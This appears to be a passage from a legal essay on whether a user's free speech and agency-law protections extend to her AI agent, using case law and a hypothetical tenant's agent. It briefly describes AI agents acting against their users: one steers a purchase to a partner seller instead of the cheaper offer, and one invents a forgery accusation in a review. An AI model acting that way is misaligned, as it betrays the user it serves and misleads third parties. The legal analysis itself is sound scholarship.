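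Some writers would protect part of what AI systems produce. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, thinks protection should last as long as there is evidence of a human link to the output. Courts would ask, among other things, how much of the training data people wrote and whether the prompt shaped the result. Today's chatbots still qualify under this test. The question about prompts is a good one, but the one about training data isn't, because if a developer replaced human writing with AI-generated text and the model kept giving the same answers, it would be strange for users to lose their right to read them. Crawford's proposal in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* is better in this respect, because it depends on what a person contributed to the particular expression.

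Branum would stop looking for an author and ask instead whose rights a law burdens and whether the burden is justified. A court could then reject the governor's law on behalf of readers without deciding whether anyone had spoken. This is probably the most workable of these proposals, but a court would still have to decide how strong the readers' right is, and Salib and Barthold disagree about that.

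Iorio told the panel that some of the things developers do to create AI systems are expressive but many aren't, so neither "everything is speech" nor "nothing is speech" is right. The hard part, she said, is working out which are expressive and how the government can protect people from harm. Barthold, another panelist, gave examples of choices he considers expressive, such as whether a model has a sense of humour and how firmly it tells users they are wrong. A court could accept both examples and still treat the number of emails an agent may send in an hour, or whether it must ask before publishing an accusation, as ordinary product design.

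## What agency law passes between principal and agent

Agency law determines when one person's act legally counts as another's. If a broker sells a client's flat, the client has sold it. If a van driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, his employer may have to pay, which is why Ayres and Balkin start from agency law. But agency can also help the person who acts. A gardener who walks onto private land to prune the trees isn't trespassing if the owner sent him. If an AI agent could share its user's legal position in the same way, some of its acts might be lawful because the user was entitled to do them.

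American courts often look for agency rules in the Restatement of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 1.01 of the current edition (*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006), an agency begins when the principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. They don't need a contract, so a neighbour who agrees to collect a parcel can be an agent. The agent then owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which means acting for her benefit in everything connected with the job. Unless she knowingly consents, he may not take a commission from the other side of a deal or use her confidential information for his own purposes. He must also stay within his authority and follow her lawful instructions.

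Only persons, including companies, can be principals or agents. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* quotes the Restatement's official commentary, which describes a computer program as "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The commentary groups programs with animals and inanimate objects as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In one case in its notes, the dog a man used to commit a robbery counted as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery law.

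The commentary relies on an article by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a programmed machine can't be an agent because it owes no duties, has no will or interests of its own, and can't be a party to a lawsuit. Powell thinks this describes older software that only followed fixed instructions, and would treat systems that can handle unexpected situations as persons under agency law. The commentary leaves some room for this view because it classifies programs as instruments only "at present".

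Today's AI agents do handle unexpected situations, which weakens Sommer's point about will. His other points are as strong as before, because an AI agent still has no money to pay a judgment and no legal duties to anyone. Powell also discusses Shawn Bayern's proposal to put software in control of a limited liability company with no human members. That company could be a legal agent, but the company, not the software, would hold the rights and owe the duties. State legislatures could also amend their company laws to prevent this arrangement.

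Calling software an instrument doesn't necessarily hurt its user. Someone who posts a letter has sent it herself, and no agent needs to consent for that to be true. The classification becomes awkward when the software decides what to buy or whom to write to, because the rules on authority cover such decisions when human agents make them.

### Authority to buy a heater

Suppose the tenant, while she waits for a repairer, asks a human assistant to buy an electric heater for no more than $100. He has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes she wants, based on what she has told him. That covers buying a $90 heater. It probably also covers paying a small delivery charge that she never mentioned, if the total stays within $100, because authority includes the ordinary steps needed to do the job.

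If he spends $150, he has exceeded his actual authority, but she may still owe the shop the money. Suppose she once told the shop that this assistant does her buying and never mentioned a limit. The shop could reasonably believe from her words that he was allowed to spend $150. He would then have *apparent authority*, and the sale would bind her. She could try to recover the extra $50 from him. Riedl and Desai (2025) suggest a similar remedy in *AI Agents and the Law*, using an example about an overnight delivery.

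If she had told the shop nothing, she could refuse the heater or accept it after the fact. Lawyers call such acceptance *ratification*, which the Restatement defines as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The law then treats the purchase as if she had authorised it from the start. If she learns the price and runs the heater all weekend, she has probably ratified the purchase.

These rules fit software unevenly. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it is doubtful whether an AI agent has beliefs in the sense the law requires. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood the instruction to allow, but that can also be hard to work out. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A shopper usually wants the best price, but during a bird flu outbreak she might prefer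 expensive eggs to none. An AI agent that guesses wrong can't repay the difference as a human assistant could, so the loss falls on the user, the shop or the company that runs the agent.

Apparent authority is easier to adapt. The Restatement applies it to "an agent or other actor", so it doesn't depend on whether the actor has consented to be an agent. If the tenant connects her payment card and her shop account to an AI agent, the shop can fairly argue that she has presented the agent as able to buy things for her.

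Ratification depends on what the principal knows. The company AC Referral sent an advertising text message without the recipient's permission, and a consumer sued three lenders and two marketing companies, claiming they had ratified it. The Ninth Circuit ruled for all five, as the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) explains. Four of them could not have ratified the text because AC Referral was not their agent and hadn't claimed to be. The fifth had an agency relationship with AC Referral, but it didn't know about the violation and had no information that should have made it investigate.

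An AI agent that emails a councillor in the tenant's name claims to act for her, so whether she has ratified the email would depend mainly on what she knows. She hasn't ratified it if she doesn't know about it. If the councillor replies and she reads the exchange and continues it, she probably has. This is close to Salib's idea that a user speaks when she adopts a model's words as her own, except that ratification also applies retroactively, from the moment the agent sent them.

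### Contracts that software makes

Legislatures addressed much of this problem for commercial transactions more than twenty years ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It uses "electronic agent" to mean a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. The official comments treat such a program as a tool, despite the name.

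Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this with any kind of evidence, such as a password or another security procedure. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of her electronic agent. Section 14 also allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The tenant's agent and the repairer's agent could therefore agree on a price of $240 while the tenant and the repairer were asleep, and the contract could bind both people.

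Section 10 of the 1999 law deals with mistakes. If the tenant orders from a shop's automated system and types 10 heaters when she means one, she can cancel as long as the system gave her no chance to catch the error. She must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions about the goods, and not have benefited from them. But the section covers only an individual's mistake in dealing with someone else's program. If her own agent orders 10 heaters, she hasn't mistyped anything and would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake in contracts. The repairer might be able to use section 10 if he mistyped his price in a chat with her agent.

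The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act doesn't determine when the action is attributable to that person.

These statutes help the tenant and the repairer enforce their deal against each other. They don't legalize anything she does. A fraudulent order is still fraudulent after a court attributes it to the sender. The statutes also apply to transactions, so they have little to do with her review of the landlord.

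### Privileges pass to an agent, but immunities do not

Whether an agent shares its principal's protection depends on the kind of protection. A *privilege to act* makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful, as an owner's permission does for a gardener working on the owner's land. (This is different from attorney–client privilege, which keeps conversations confidential.) An *immunity* exempts a particular person from being sued or held liable, but the act remains wrongful. For example, a diplomat who shoplifts may be immune from prosecution, but that immunity does not cover a friend who shoplifts for him.

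The second edition of the Restatement states the two rules separately. Under section 345, an agent may do what would otherwise be a tort if his principal is privileged to have an agent do it and has authorised him to do it. Under section 347(1), an agent "does not have the immunities of his principal", even when he acts at the principal's direction.

The Florida District Court of Appeal applied the second rule in *United States Fidelity & Guaranty Co. v. Friedman* (1989). A company rented a shop under a lease that protected it from claims by the landlord's insurer. After the shop caught fire, the insurer paid the landlord, then sued Norman Friedman, an officer of the company, alleging that his negligence had caused the fire. Friedman argued that he shared the company's protection. An earlier edition of the Restatement would have helped him, because it gave agents any immunities that weren't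 personal to the principal. The court followed the newer text and quoted the drafters' explanation that immunities, "unlike privileges, are not delegable". But it sent the case back to determine whether the parties to the lease had meant to protect employees as well. People can therefore use a contract to give agents some protections that agency law doesn't.

In *Lewis v. Clarke* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tribal government's immunity did not protect an employee who was sued personally over a crash on the job. William Clarke, a limousine driver for the Mohegan Tribe's gaming authority, was taking casino customers home when he hit Brian and Michelle Lewis's car from behind on a Connecticut motorway. Tribes are generally immune from lawsuits, and the authority had consented to be sued only in the tribe's own gaming court. The Lewises sued Clarke personally in a state court.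 He argued that he had been doing the tribe's work and that tribal law required the authority to cover his losses. All eight justices who took part ruled against him, according to SCOTUSblog. The Court reasoned that a judgment would bind Clarke and not the tribe, and that it made no difference who eventually paid.

*Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) is closer to what AI agents do, because it involved automated messages. The US Navy hired an advertising agency, Campbell-Ewald, to recruit by text message, and approved texts only to young adults who had agreed to receive them. A subcontractor sent the texts to more than 100,000 people. One was Jose Gomez, who was nearly 40 and said he had never agreed. Federal law restricts such texts, but the Navy was immune. The Supreme Court held that the agency didn't share the Navy's immunity, and that it had no protection if, as Gomez alleged, it had broken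 both the law and the Navy's instructions.

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the principal's protection extended to its agent. The government hired a company to redirect part of the Missouri River, and the company's dikes washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsleys' farm. The company wasn't liable because the government had the legal right to do the work and had validly authorised it, and the company had done only what its contract required.

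GEO Group, a private prison company, tried to have *Yearsley* treated as an immunity. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, where it made detainees clean the common areas without pay. Those who refused faced up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued on behalf of the others. GEO argued that the government had authorised its policies, but the trial court found no instruction in the contract to adopt them. GEO wanted to appeal immediately, which it could do only if it had a right not to stand trial, a right it called "derivative sovereign immunity".

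On 25 February 2026, in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, every justice rejected that claim. Justice Kagan's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, explains that *Yearsley* protects contractors "only when—and only because" they have acted lawfully, so it is a defence, not an immunity. GEO therefore can't appeal until the trial court's proceedings end. Justice Alito agreed with the result but thought the majority's line between defences and immunities was too simple, since government officials, for instance, have a "qualified immunity" that often depends on whether they broke the law. He has a point about the labels, but the dispute doesn't affect the rule for agents, which is that a contractor can rely on the government's valid permission but not on its immunity from suit.

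Free speech seems closer to a privilege than to an immunity in this sense. If the First Amendment protects a leaflet from a law, the person who hands it out has done nothing unlawful, so a court doesn't have to excuse him personally. This fits the paid-speaker cases, where the campaigners' right also protected their use of paid petition circulators, and it supports the idea that a user's speech right can cover a helper she has authorised. This is only an analogy, though, because sections 345 and 347 are about torts, and the Supreme Court didn't rely on them in those cases.

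Under the analogy, the limits of section 345 also apply. The principal must be free to use an agent for the act, and some acts are too personal to delegate. The tenant can't have someone else vote for her or swear that her testimony is true. She must also have authorised the act. If she told a sensible assistant to get the heating fixed and the landlord stopped replying, he might well think she wanted him to write to a councillor, but hardly that she wanted him to invent a forgery.

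Taken literally, section 345 doesn't apply to software, because software isn't an agent in the legal sense. That may not matter much for privileges. If the AI agent is the tenant's instrument, the tenant is the one acting, so she can rely on her own privilege without transferring it.

The difference matters more for immunities. Suppose the tribe's limousine had driven itself. Without Clarke to sue, the Lewises would have had to sue the companies that made the car and its software, unless they went to the tribe's own court. Section 347 normally leaves an injured person with someone to hold responsible, even if the principal is immune. With an AI agent, it can do so only if courts refuse to extend the user's immunity to the developer, and *Campbell-Ewald* suggests that they would refuse.

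### When attribution brings liability

In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley argues that agency law lets people act through others but stops them from using this to escape the consequences. In two well-known disputes over automated systems, companies tried and failed to disclaim responsibility for the systems' decisions.

In 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, it argued that it wasn't liable for what its "agents, servants, or representatives" told people, including a chatbot. Desai and Riedl (2026) recount in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the airline also suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt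 v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, since employers are usually responsible for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether software can be an agent, because it treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The decision doesn't bind American courts, and Moffatt was the airline's customer, not its principal or agent. It is still a good example of how easily software's words can be attributed to a company that chose to use it.

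In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is a company, Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that the software disadvantages people who are older, Black, female or disabled, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. Workday replied that the federal discrimination laws apply to employers, and that it wasn't the applicants' employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

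The court also declined to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people, because it thought doing so "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*). The applicants sued Workday as the agent, rather than its software. Workday can agree to do a job for its customers and can pay damages if it breaks the law.

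On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over practices that merely have an unequal effect on older people. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way, HR Dive reported. On 22 June 2026 the court rejected most of another set of challenges by Workday, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary.

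The court dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against her as an Asian American and struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for how it hired its own staff, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

Mobley's theory could cause problems for companies that sell personal AI agents. If a company that screens applicants for an employer can be the employer's agent, perhaps a company that shops and writes for the tenant can be her agent. The company could then rely on her privileges when it acted within its authority, but it would also owe her a duty of loyalty and be liable for its own torts.

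### Using agency law as a design guide

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, don't want the law to treat AI agents as legal agents. They criticise Ayres and Balkin for writing as though software could exercise the care of a fiduciary, but acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin ultimately ask which people should be responsible. They propose using agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, including how to limit an agent's authority, keep it loyal, and tell outsiders whom it acts for.

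Desai and Riedl's account of an agent's authority relies heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. An AI agent can't buy two pints of blueberries at no more than $4 each unless a shop's systems accept the order. The shop could, for example, reject orders above a certain amount until the account holder confirms them. A human agent who has to report to his principal can disobey and hope that nobody notices, but a program has much less room to disobey if its developer has built the report into the system.

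This works best when an agent uses an interface that the shop designed for it. Many agents instead use ordinary web pages through a browser, as Perplexity's assistant did on Amazon's site over Amazon's objections. A shop has less control over these agents, although it can still refuse a payment or cancel an order.

Loyalty is harder to build into an AI agent. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The AI agent may still look helpful, because it stayed within her budget and she never learned about the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai would therefore add loyalty to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the qualities companies usually train into their models.

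Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents to disclose whom they act for. If a human buyer doesn't mention that he has a principal, the seller can hold him personally to the contract, so he has a good reason to disclose the principal. An AI agent has no such reason because nobody can sue it. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain what they are about to do so that users can prevent mistakes.

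*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, doubts that an AI agent can be loyal in the legal sense. The paper points out that a model takes instructions from the company that trains it, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user. A developer's safety rules normally override the user's wishes. If they didn't, the agent might become an "AI henchman" that carried out illegal orders. Software also can't agree to anything, hold property or lose a professional licence. The paper notes that a traveller who books through an airline's own AI agent is the third party dealing with the agent, not its principal.

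The point about safety rules is weaker than it seems. Human agents don't have to follow unlawful instructions either, and nobody thinks a lawyer is disloyal for refusing to forge a document. Deals with sellers are a better example because they set the company's interests against the user's without protecting anyone else. The point about consent is right, but Desai and Riedl agree with it, which is why they treat agency law as a guide for designers.

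Their proposal leaves the user with little remedy. Training can make an agent behave loyally most of the time, but when it fails, the user can't sue the agent. She needs a person or company that owes her the duty. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible candidate is the service provider, acting as her legal agent and taking full responsibility for what its software does. Providers have little reason to volunteer for this role, and the paper notes that they often use their terms of service to cap their liability and send disputes to arbitration.

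## Which of an agent's actions count as speech

An AI agent can't inherit a free speech right that its user doesn't have. This limits derivative protection a good deal, because most of what people do isn't speech. In *Dallas v. Stanglin* (1989), the Supreme Court observed that almost any activity, even walking down the street, has some "kernel of expression", but held that this isn't enough for First Amendment protection. A tenant who hires a repairer herself has no free speech objection to a law capping his fee, so she has none when her agent hires him.

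An agent's speech is hard to separate from its conduct because it does nearly everything with text. The same model writes a complaint to a councillor and the instruction that makes a browser press "Pay". Courts have tests for separating the two, but they developed them for people, who seldom do so much by writing.

### From an upside-down flag to talk therapy

In May 1970, days after National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University, a Seattle student named Harold Spence taped a peace symbol to an American flag and hung it upside down from his window. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for misusing the flag because he meant to send a message and people who saw the flag that week would have understood it. Someone who pays a repairer normally doesn't mean to send a message, and people who saw the payment wouldn't normally see one. The tenant couldn't change that by attaching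 a note about housing policy, because the Court reasoned in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the case about military recruiters, that conduct isn't inherently expressive if people need an explanation to see the message. Otherwise, anyone could turn a refusal to pay tax into speech by announcing that it was a protest.

Since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court has treated limits on political donations as limits on First Amendment freedoms, so the amendment covers a donation that an agent makes to a rent-control campaign on its user's instructions.

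The *Spence* test is for conduct without words. Courts don't usually require writers to prove they had a particular message in mind, and *Hurley* gives Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" as an example of protected expression. Supporters of protection can therefore argue that the tenant's email doesn't have to pass the *Spence* test. Opponents can answer that Carroll did have an intention, which was to write nonsense.

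Even expressive conduct often loses in court, because a law aimed at something other than the message faces only intermediate scrutiny. In David O'Brien's draft-card case, the government wanted men to keep their cards so that the draft would run smoothly, and burning a card interfered with that regardless of the owner's views on the war. If a tenants' union had its members' agents cancel their rent payments at the same minute as a protest, that would probably be expressive. But a law requiring a person to confirm any change to a recurring payment would very likely survive, because it would apply equally to protesters and to people who had changed banks.

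People can also break the law with words. In the 1940s a union of ice sellers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler, Empire Storage, to make it agree to stop supplying sellers who hadn't joined. Such an agreement would have broken Missouri's law against restraints of trade. The union argued that its placards were truthful statements about a labour dispute, but in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949) the Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing because the union was using words to bring about an illegal agreement. If several landlords' AI agents agreed on a common rent, a state could likewise punish the price-fixing even though it consisted entirely of messages.

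Other laws affect speakers without raising a First Amendment question. New York officials tried to close an adult bookshop near Buffalo for a year under a public health law after an undercover deputy saw prostitution there. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court held that the shop had no First Amendment defence because the prostitution had nothing to do with the books. Justice O'Connor added that any other rule would require free speech analysis when police arrest a newscaster for a traffic violation. By this reasoning, a state could shut down a company for moving customers' money without a licence, even if its agents also wrote letters to newspapers. The Court would examine more closely a law that singled out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's tax on ink and paper did. O'Connor would also have examined the closure more closely if officials had used the health law as a pretext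 for suppressing the books.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the best precedent for protecting agents that gather and report information. Vermont pharmacies sold data companies their records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and the companies' reports helped drug manufacturers plan sales visits. Vermont banned the sale and use of these records for marketing without the doctor's consent, arguing that the data was a commodity. The Supreme Court struck down the law and described creating and sharing information as speech. It added that Vermont would have lost even if the data were only a commodity, because the law singled out particular speakers and content. An agent's readable summary of a building's inspection records looks more like speech than a table of prescriptions does. Computers presumably did much of the compiling for the data companies, too, and the Court didn't treat that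 as a reason to rule against them. But people chose to produce and sell those reports, so *Sorrell* leaves open whether information must have a human author to count as speech.

A state might try to avoid this by classifying an agent's output as action rather than speech. Colorado tried something similar with therapy in a 2019 law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and to help with gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who works only by talking, sued. The lower courts ruled against her, holding that the law regulated professional conduct and affected her speech only incidentally.

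In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Justice Gorsuch wrote for eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it a "treatment". The state's law might often apply to physical methods such as electric shocks, but the Court looked at how it applied to Chiles, who only spoke. Gorsuch relied on *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which California had convicted a man of disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan about the draft. Disturbing the peace often involves physical conduct such as brawling, but Cohen had only displayed words.

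Gorsuch also explained that a state regulating conduct may incidentally restrict speech if the words are closely tied to separately unlawful conduct, as in *Giboney*. It may also restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag. Neither applied to Colorado's law, because the changes Chiles discussed with her clients were lawful for them to attempt, and the state objected to what she was telling them.

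After *Chiles*, a legislature can't take the tenant's email outside the First Amendment by calling it an "automated action". It probably also couldn't make lobbying by software an offence and then treat the email as part of that offence, because there would be no separate unlawful conduct. But Chiles only spoke, whereas an agent also spends money and changes settings. She is also a person who chose her words, so the case doesn't establish that text from a model is anyone's speech.

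Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a viewpoint-neutral law would have been a harder case. A rule that barred agents from giving any individual medical advice might be such a law. Justice Jackson dissented because she thought Colorado was regulating a treatment and restricted words only because the treatment consists of words. A state could use her reasoning to defend regulating agents as a service, but no other justice accepted it.

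### Code that people read and code that runs

Programmers had a similar dispute with the government in the 1990s, when American export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed, and held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The panel didn't extend this to object code, the form that a machine runs. The panel's decision isn't binding, as Mark and Scher point out. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.

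Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. He needed a licence to export the code electronically, but not to export the same code in a printed book. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which communicates ideas among musicians even though most people can't read it. It sent the case back so that a judge could weigh the government's interest in what the code might be used to do.

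*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that a program can count as speech and still be restricted for what it does. Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted DeCSS, a program for getting past the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued under a federal law against such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that DeCSS was speech but compared it to a skeleton key. Because the law targeted what the program did when someone ran it, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program or link to it.

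All three men wanted to publish code, but an agent's user wants to run it. The user has a weaker claim to protection as speech, because someone who uses DeCSS to copy a film isn't exchanging ideas with anybody. Mark and Scher similarly think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights, the numbers that training produces.

The code cases are most useful for analyzing agents because they distinguish what text communicates from what it makes a machine do. Like DeCSS, an instruction to click "Pay" takes effect whether or not anyone understands it, whereas the email to the councillor has no effect unless she reads it and finds it persuasive.

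A court could stretch this distinction too far. In the Character.AI case, Megan Garcia's lawyers described the app's faults as design defects. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, concedes that this resembles the approach in *Corley*, but argues that the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words, so the claim should face strict scrutiny whatever its label. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that calling a language model a product changes nothing, because books and films are products too. That is a good answer when the complaint is about something an agent wrote to a person, but a poor one when the agent has bought something, because books and films don't make purchases.

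### Trading signals and the missing decision

The precedent that agents' developers have most reason to worry about involves a program called Recurrence. Anthony Vartuli's company, AVCO, sold versions of it for as much as $4,500. Customers fed live market prices into the software, which signaled when to buy or sell futures contracts on Swiss francs or, in the last version, Japanese yen. In its advertisements, AVCO told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, without mentioning that these results came from simulated trades. Customers who used Recurrence lost a lot of money.

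The federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued AVCO and Vartuli for fraud and accused AVCO of failing to register as a trading advisor. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, but requiring people to register before they publish advice is a prior restraint, so the court had to decide whether Recurrence's signals were speech.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, Judge Sack (2000), writing for the Second Circuit, found that none of the usual reasons for protecting speech, such as the search for truth, personal autonomy and democracy, applied to the signals from AVCO's trading system, Recurrence. He accepted that words on a screen can be as fully protected as words in a book, and he thought the signals were more than commercial speech because they did more than propose a sale. But AVCO had sold Recurrence as an automatic system and expected each customer to behave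 like an "automaton". The signals were meant to cause action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". Sack saw no relevant difference between a customer who obeyed every signal and a computer that placed the trades by itself.

An AI agent that acts without asking for approval is close to the computer Sack imagined. The model writes an instruction and the browser carries it out without anyone considering whether it is a good idea. If a state made companies register agents that trade shares, it could cite *Vartuli*, and the companies would struggle to identify anyone the instructions inform. The same applies to messages between the tenant's agent and the repairer's if each program automatically acts on what the other sends.

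But in *Vartuli* it was the recipient who made no decision. When the tenant's agent emails the councillor, the sender makes no decision, and the councillor can still think about the email and ignore it. Most of the reasons for free speech that Sack lists apply to a councillor who is deciding whether to have a building inspected. Someone who wants to deny the email protection would therefore do better to rely on Salib, or on Austin and Levy, than on *Vartuli*.

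The case is also easier to distinguish when an agent asks for approval. Sack acknowledged that some customers had probably used Recurrence only for information and advice, and that what they received may well have been protected speech. The court therefore told the trial judge to limit the ban on unregistered activity to automatic trading systems, so that it wouldn't cover the program if AVCO sold it as commentary on the markets. An agent that shows its user three prices and waits for her to choose is giving her advice. But companies advertise that their agents work independently as well as that they ask for approval. AVCO lost largely because of its own advertising, so a regulator would certainly notice OpenAI's heading "Dots can work on their own".

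A year earlier, in *Taucher v. Born* (1999), publishers of books, newsletters, websites, trading manuals and software challenged the same registration rule in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and won. According to FindLaw, the court found that the regulator was trying to control speech, not trading. Some of those publishers sold software, as AVCO did, so software alone can't explain the different outcomes. Sack based his reasoning on the fact that AVCO told its customers to stop thinking.

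*Vartuli* may also be weaker than it looks. Sack warned that people often give orders in ordinary life, as officers do to soldiers and diners do to waiters, and that courts should examine each kind carefully before denying it protection. One of the three judges declined to join the constitutional discussion of the registration rule. Trading futures was also lawful, so the signals lacked the tie to a separate offence that *Chiles* seems to require. A company could reasonably argue that a signal people read, like Recurrence's, is now speech even if they always obey it. The argument would be much weaker for an instruction that only a browser receives.

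### Collecting information by machine

People usually need to gather information before they have much to say, and agents are good at gathering it. Four professors and a news publisher wanted to test whether housing and job websites discriminated by race or sex. Two of the professors planned to write bots that would browse property listings while behaving like users of different races, and to record automatically which homes each bot saw, which is called scraping. Many of the websites forbade scraping in their terms of service, and the plaintiffs feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law.

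In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let part of the plaintiffs' free speech claim proceed. He compared scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes, and described bots as tools that help people collect information they could have collected by hand. He also thought that the publicly accessible parts of websites were a public forum, like a park, where the government needs a good reason to restrict expression. This reasoning helps the tenant, because if she may read the city's inspection records and take notes, it's hard to see why she would lose that right by sending software to do it.

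In reply, the government cited *Zemel v. Rusk*, about the man who wanted to visit Cuba, and *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that journalists had no special right to enter a jail. Bates thought these cases were different because the researchers wanted only what any member of the public could see. The researchers accepted that websites might ban them. Bates also wrote that nobody has a First Amendment right to breach a paywall, any more than to steal a newspaper.

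*Sandvig* is a limited precedent. Bates decided only that the claim was plausible, and his comparison of privately owned websites to a park is open to doubt. Two years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), he concluded that violating a consumer website's terms of service alone isn't a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case as moot without answering the constitutional question.

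Human reporters have to obey general laws while they gather news, and an agent is unlikely to get more protection than they do. Two ABC reporters used false CVs to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how its staff handled meat. In 1999 the Fourth Circuit held them liable for trespass and for disloyalty to their employer, though the damages came to $2.

The public also has no general constitutional right to government records, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *McBurney v. Young* (2013). The tenant's city could probably take its inspection records offline for everyone. It would have more trouble defending a rule that left them online and prohibited only AI summaries, because that rule would restrict what people do with information they already have.

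### The tenant's five acts

| What the agent did | Is it speech? | Whose right is engaged? | Best argument against protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised the city's inspection records | Probably, since it conveys information about a public matter | The tenant's right to gather and receive information | No person wrote the summary, so there is no speech for her to receive |
| Logged in to her account and downloaded her messages | The login isn't; the messages are | The tenant's, mainly as an account holder and not as a speaker | A right to read something isn't a right to enter the computer that stores it |
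| Emailed the councillor | Yes, if it is anyone's speech | The tenant's right to speak and to petition officials; the councillor's right to receive the email | The tenant never chose to write to a politician and didn't read the email |
| Posted a review of the landlord | The opinions and accurate facts probably are; the invented forgery is a false statement of fact | Mainly the readers' right to receive; the tenant's and the developer's claims are weaker | Nobody meant to make the accusation, and readers gain nothing from it |
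| Hired and paid the repairer | The payment isn't; the messages are, but mostly as part of the deal | None under the First Amendment, for the payment | A spending limit applies whatever the messages contain |

These answers could change with the law in question, because a court considers an act together with the rule that restricts it. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a hypothetical law requiring every deli to charge $10 for a sandwich. The delis would have to write "$10" on their menus, but the law would regulate a price and affect speech only incidentally. New York's actual law instead regulated how shops described the extra cost of paying by credit card, which the Court treated as a regulation of speech. A law that limited agents to spending $200 without approval would be like the sandwich law, even though it would stop the tenant's agent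 from writing "I accept $240" to the repairer. If the state let agents hire repairers but forbade them to mention that a landlord had neglected the building, it would be restricting speech.

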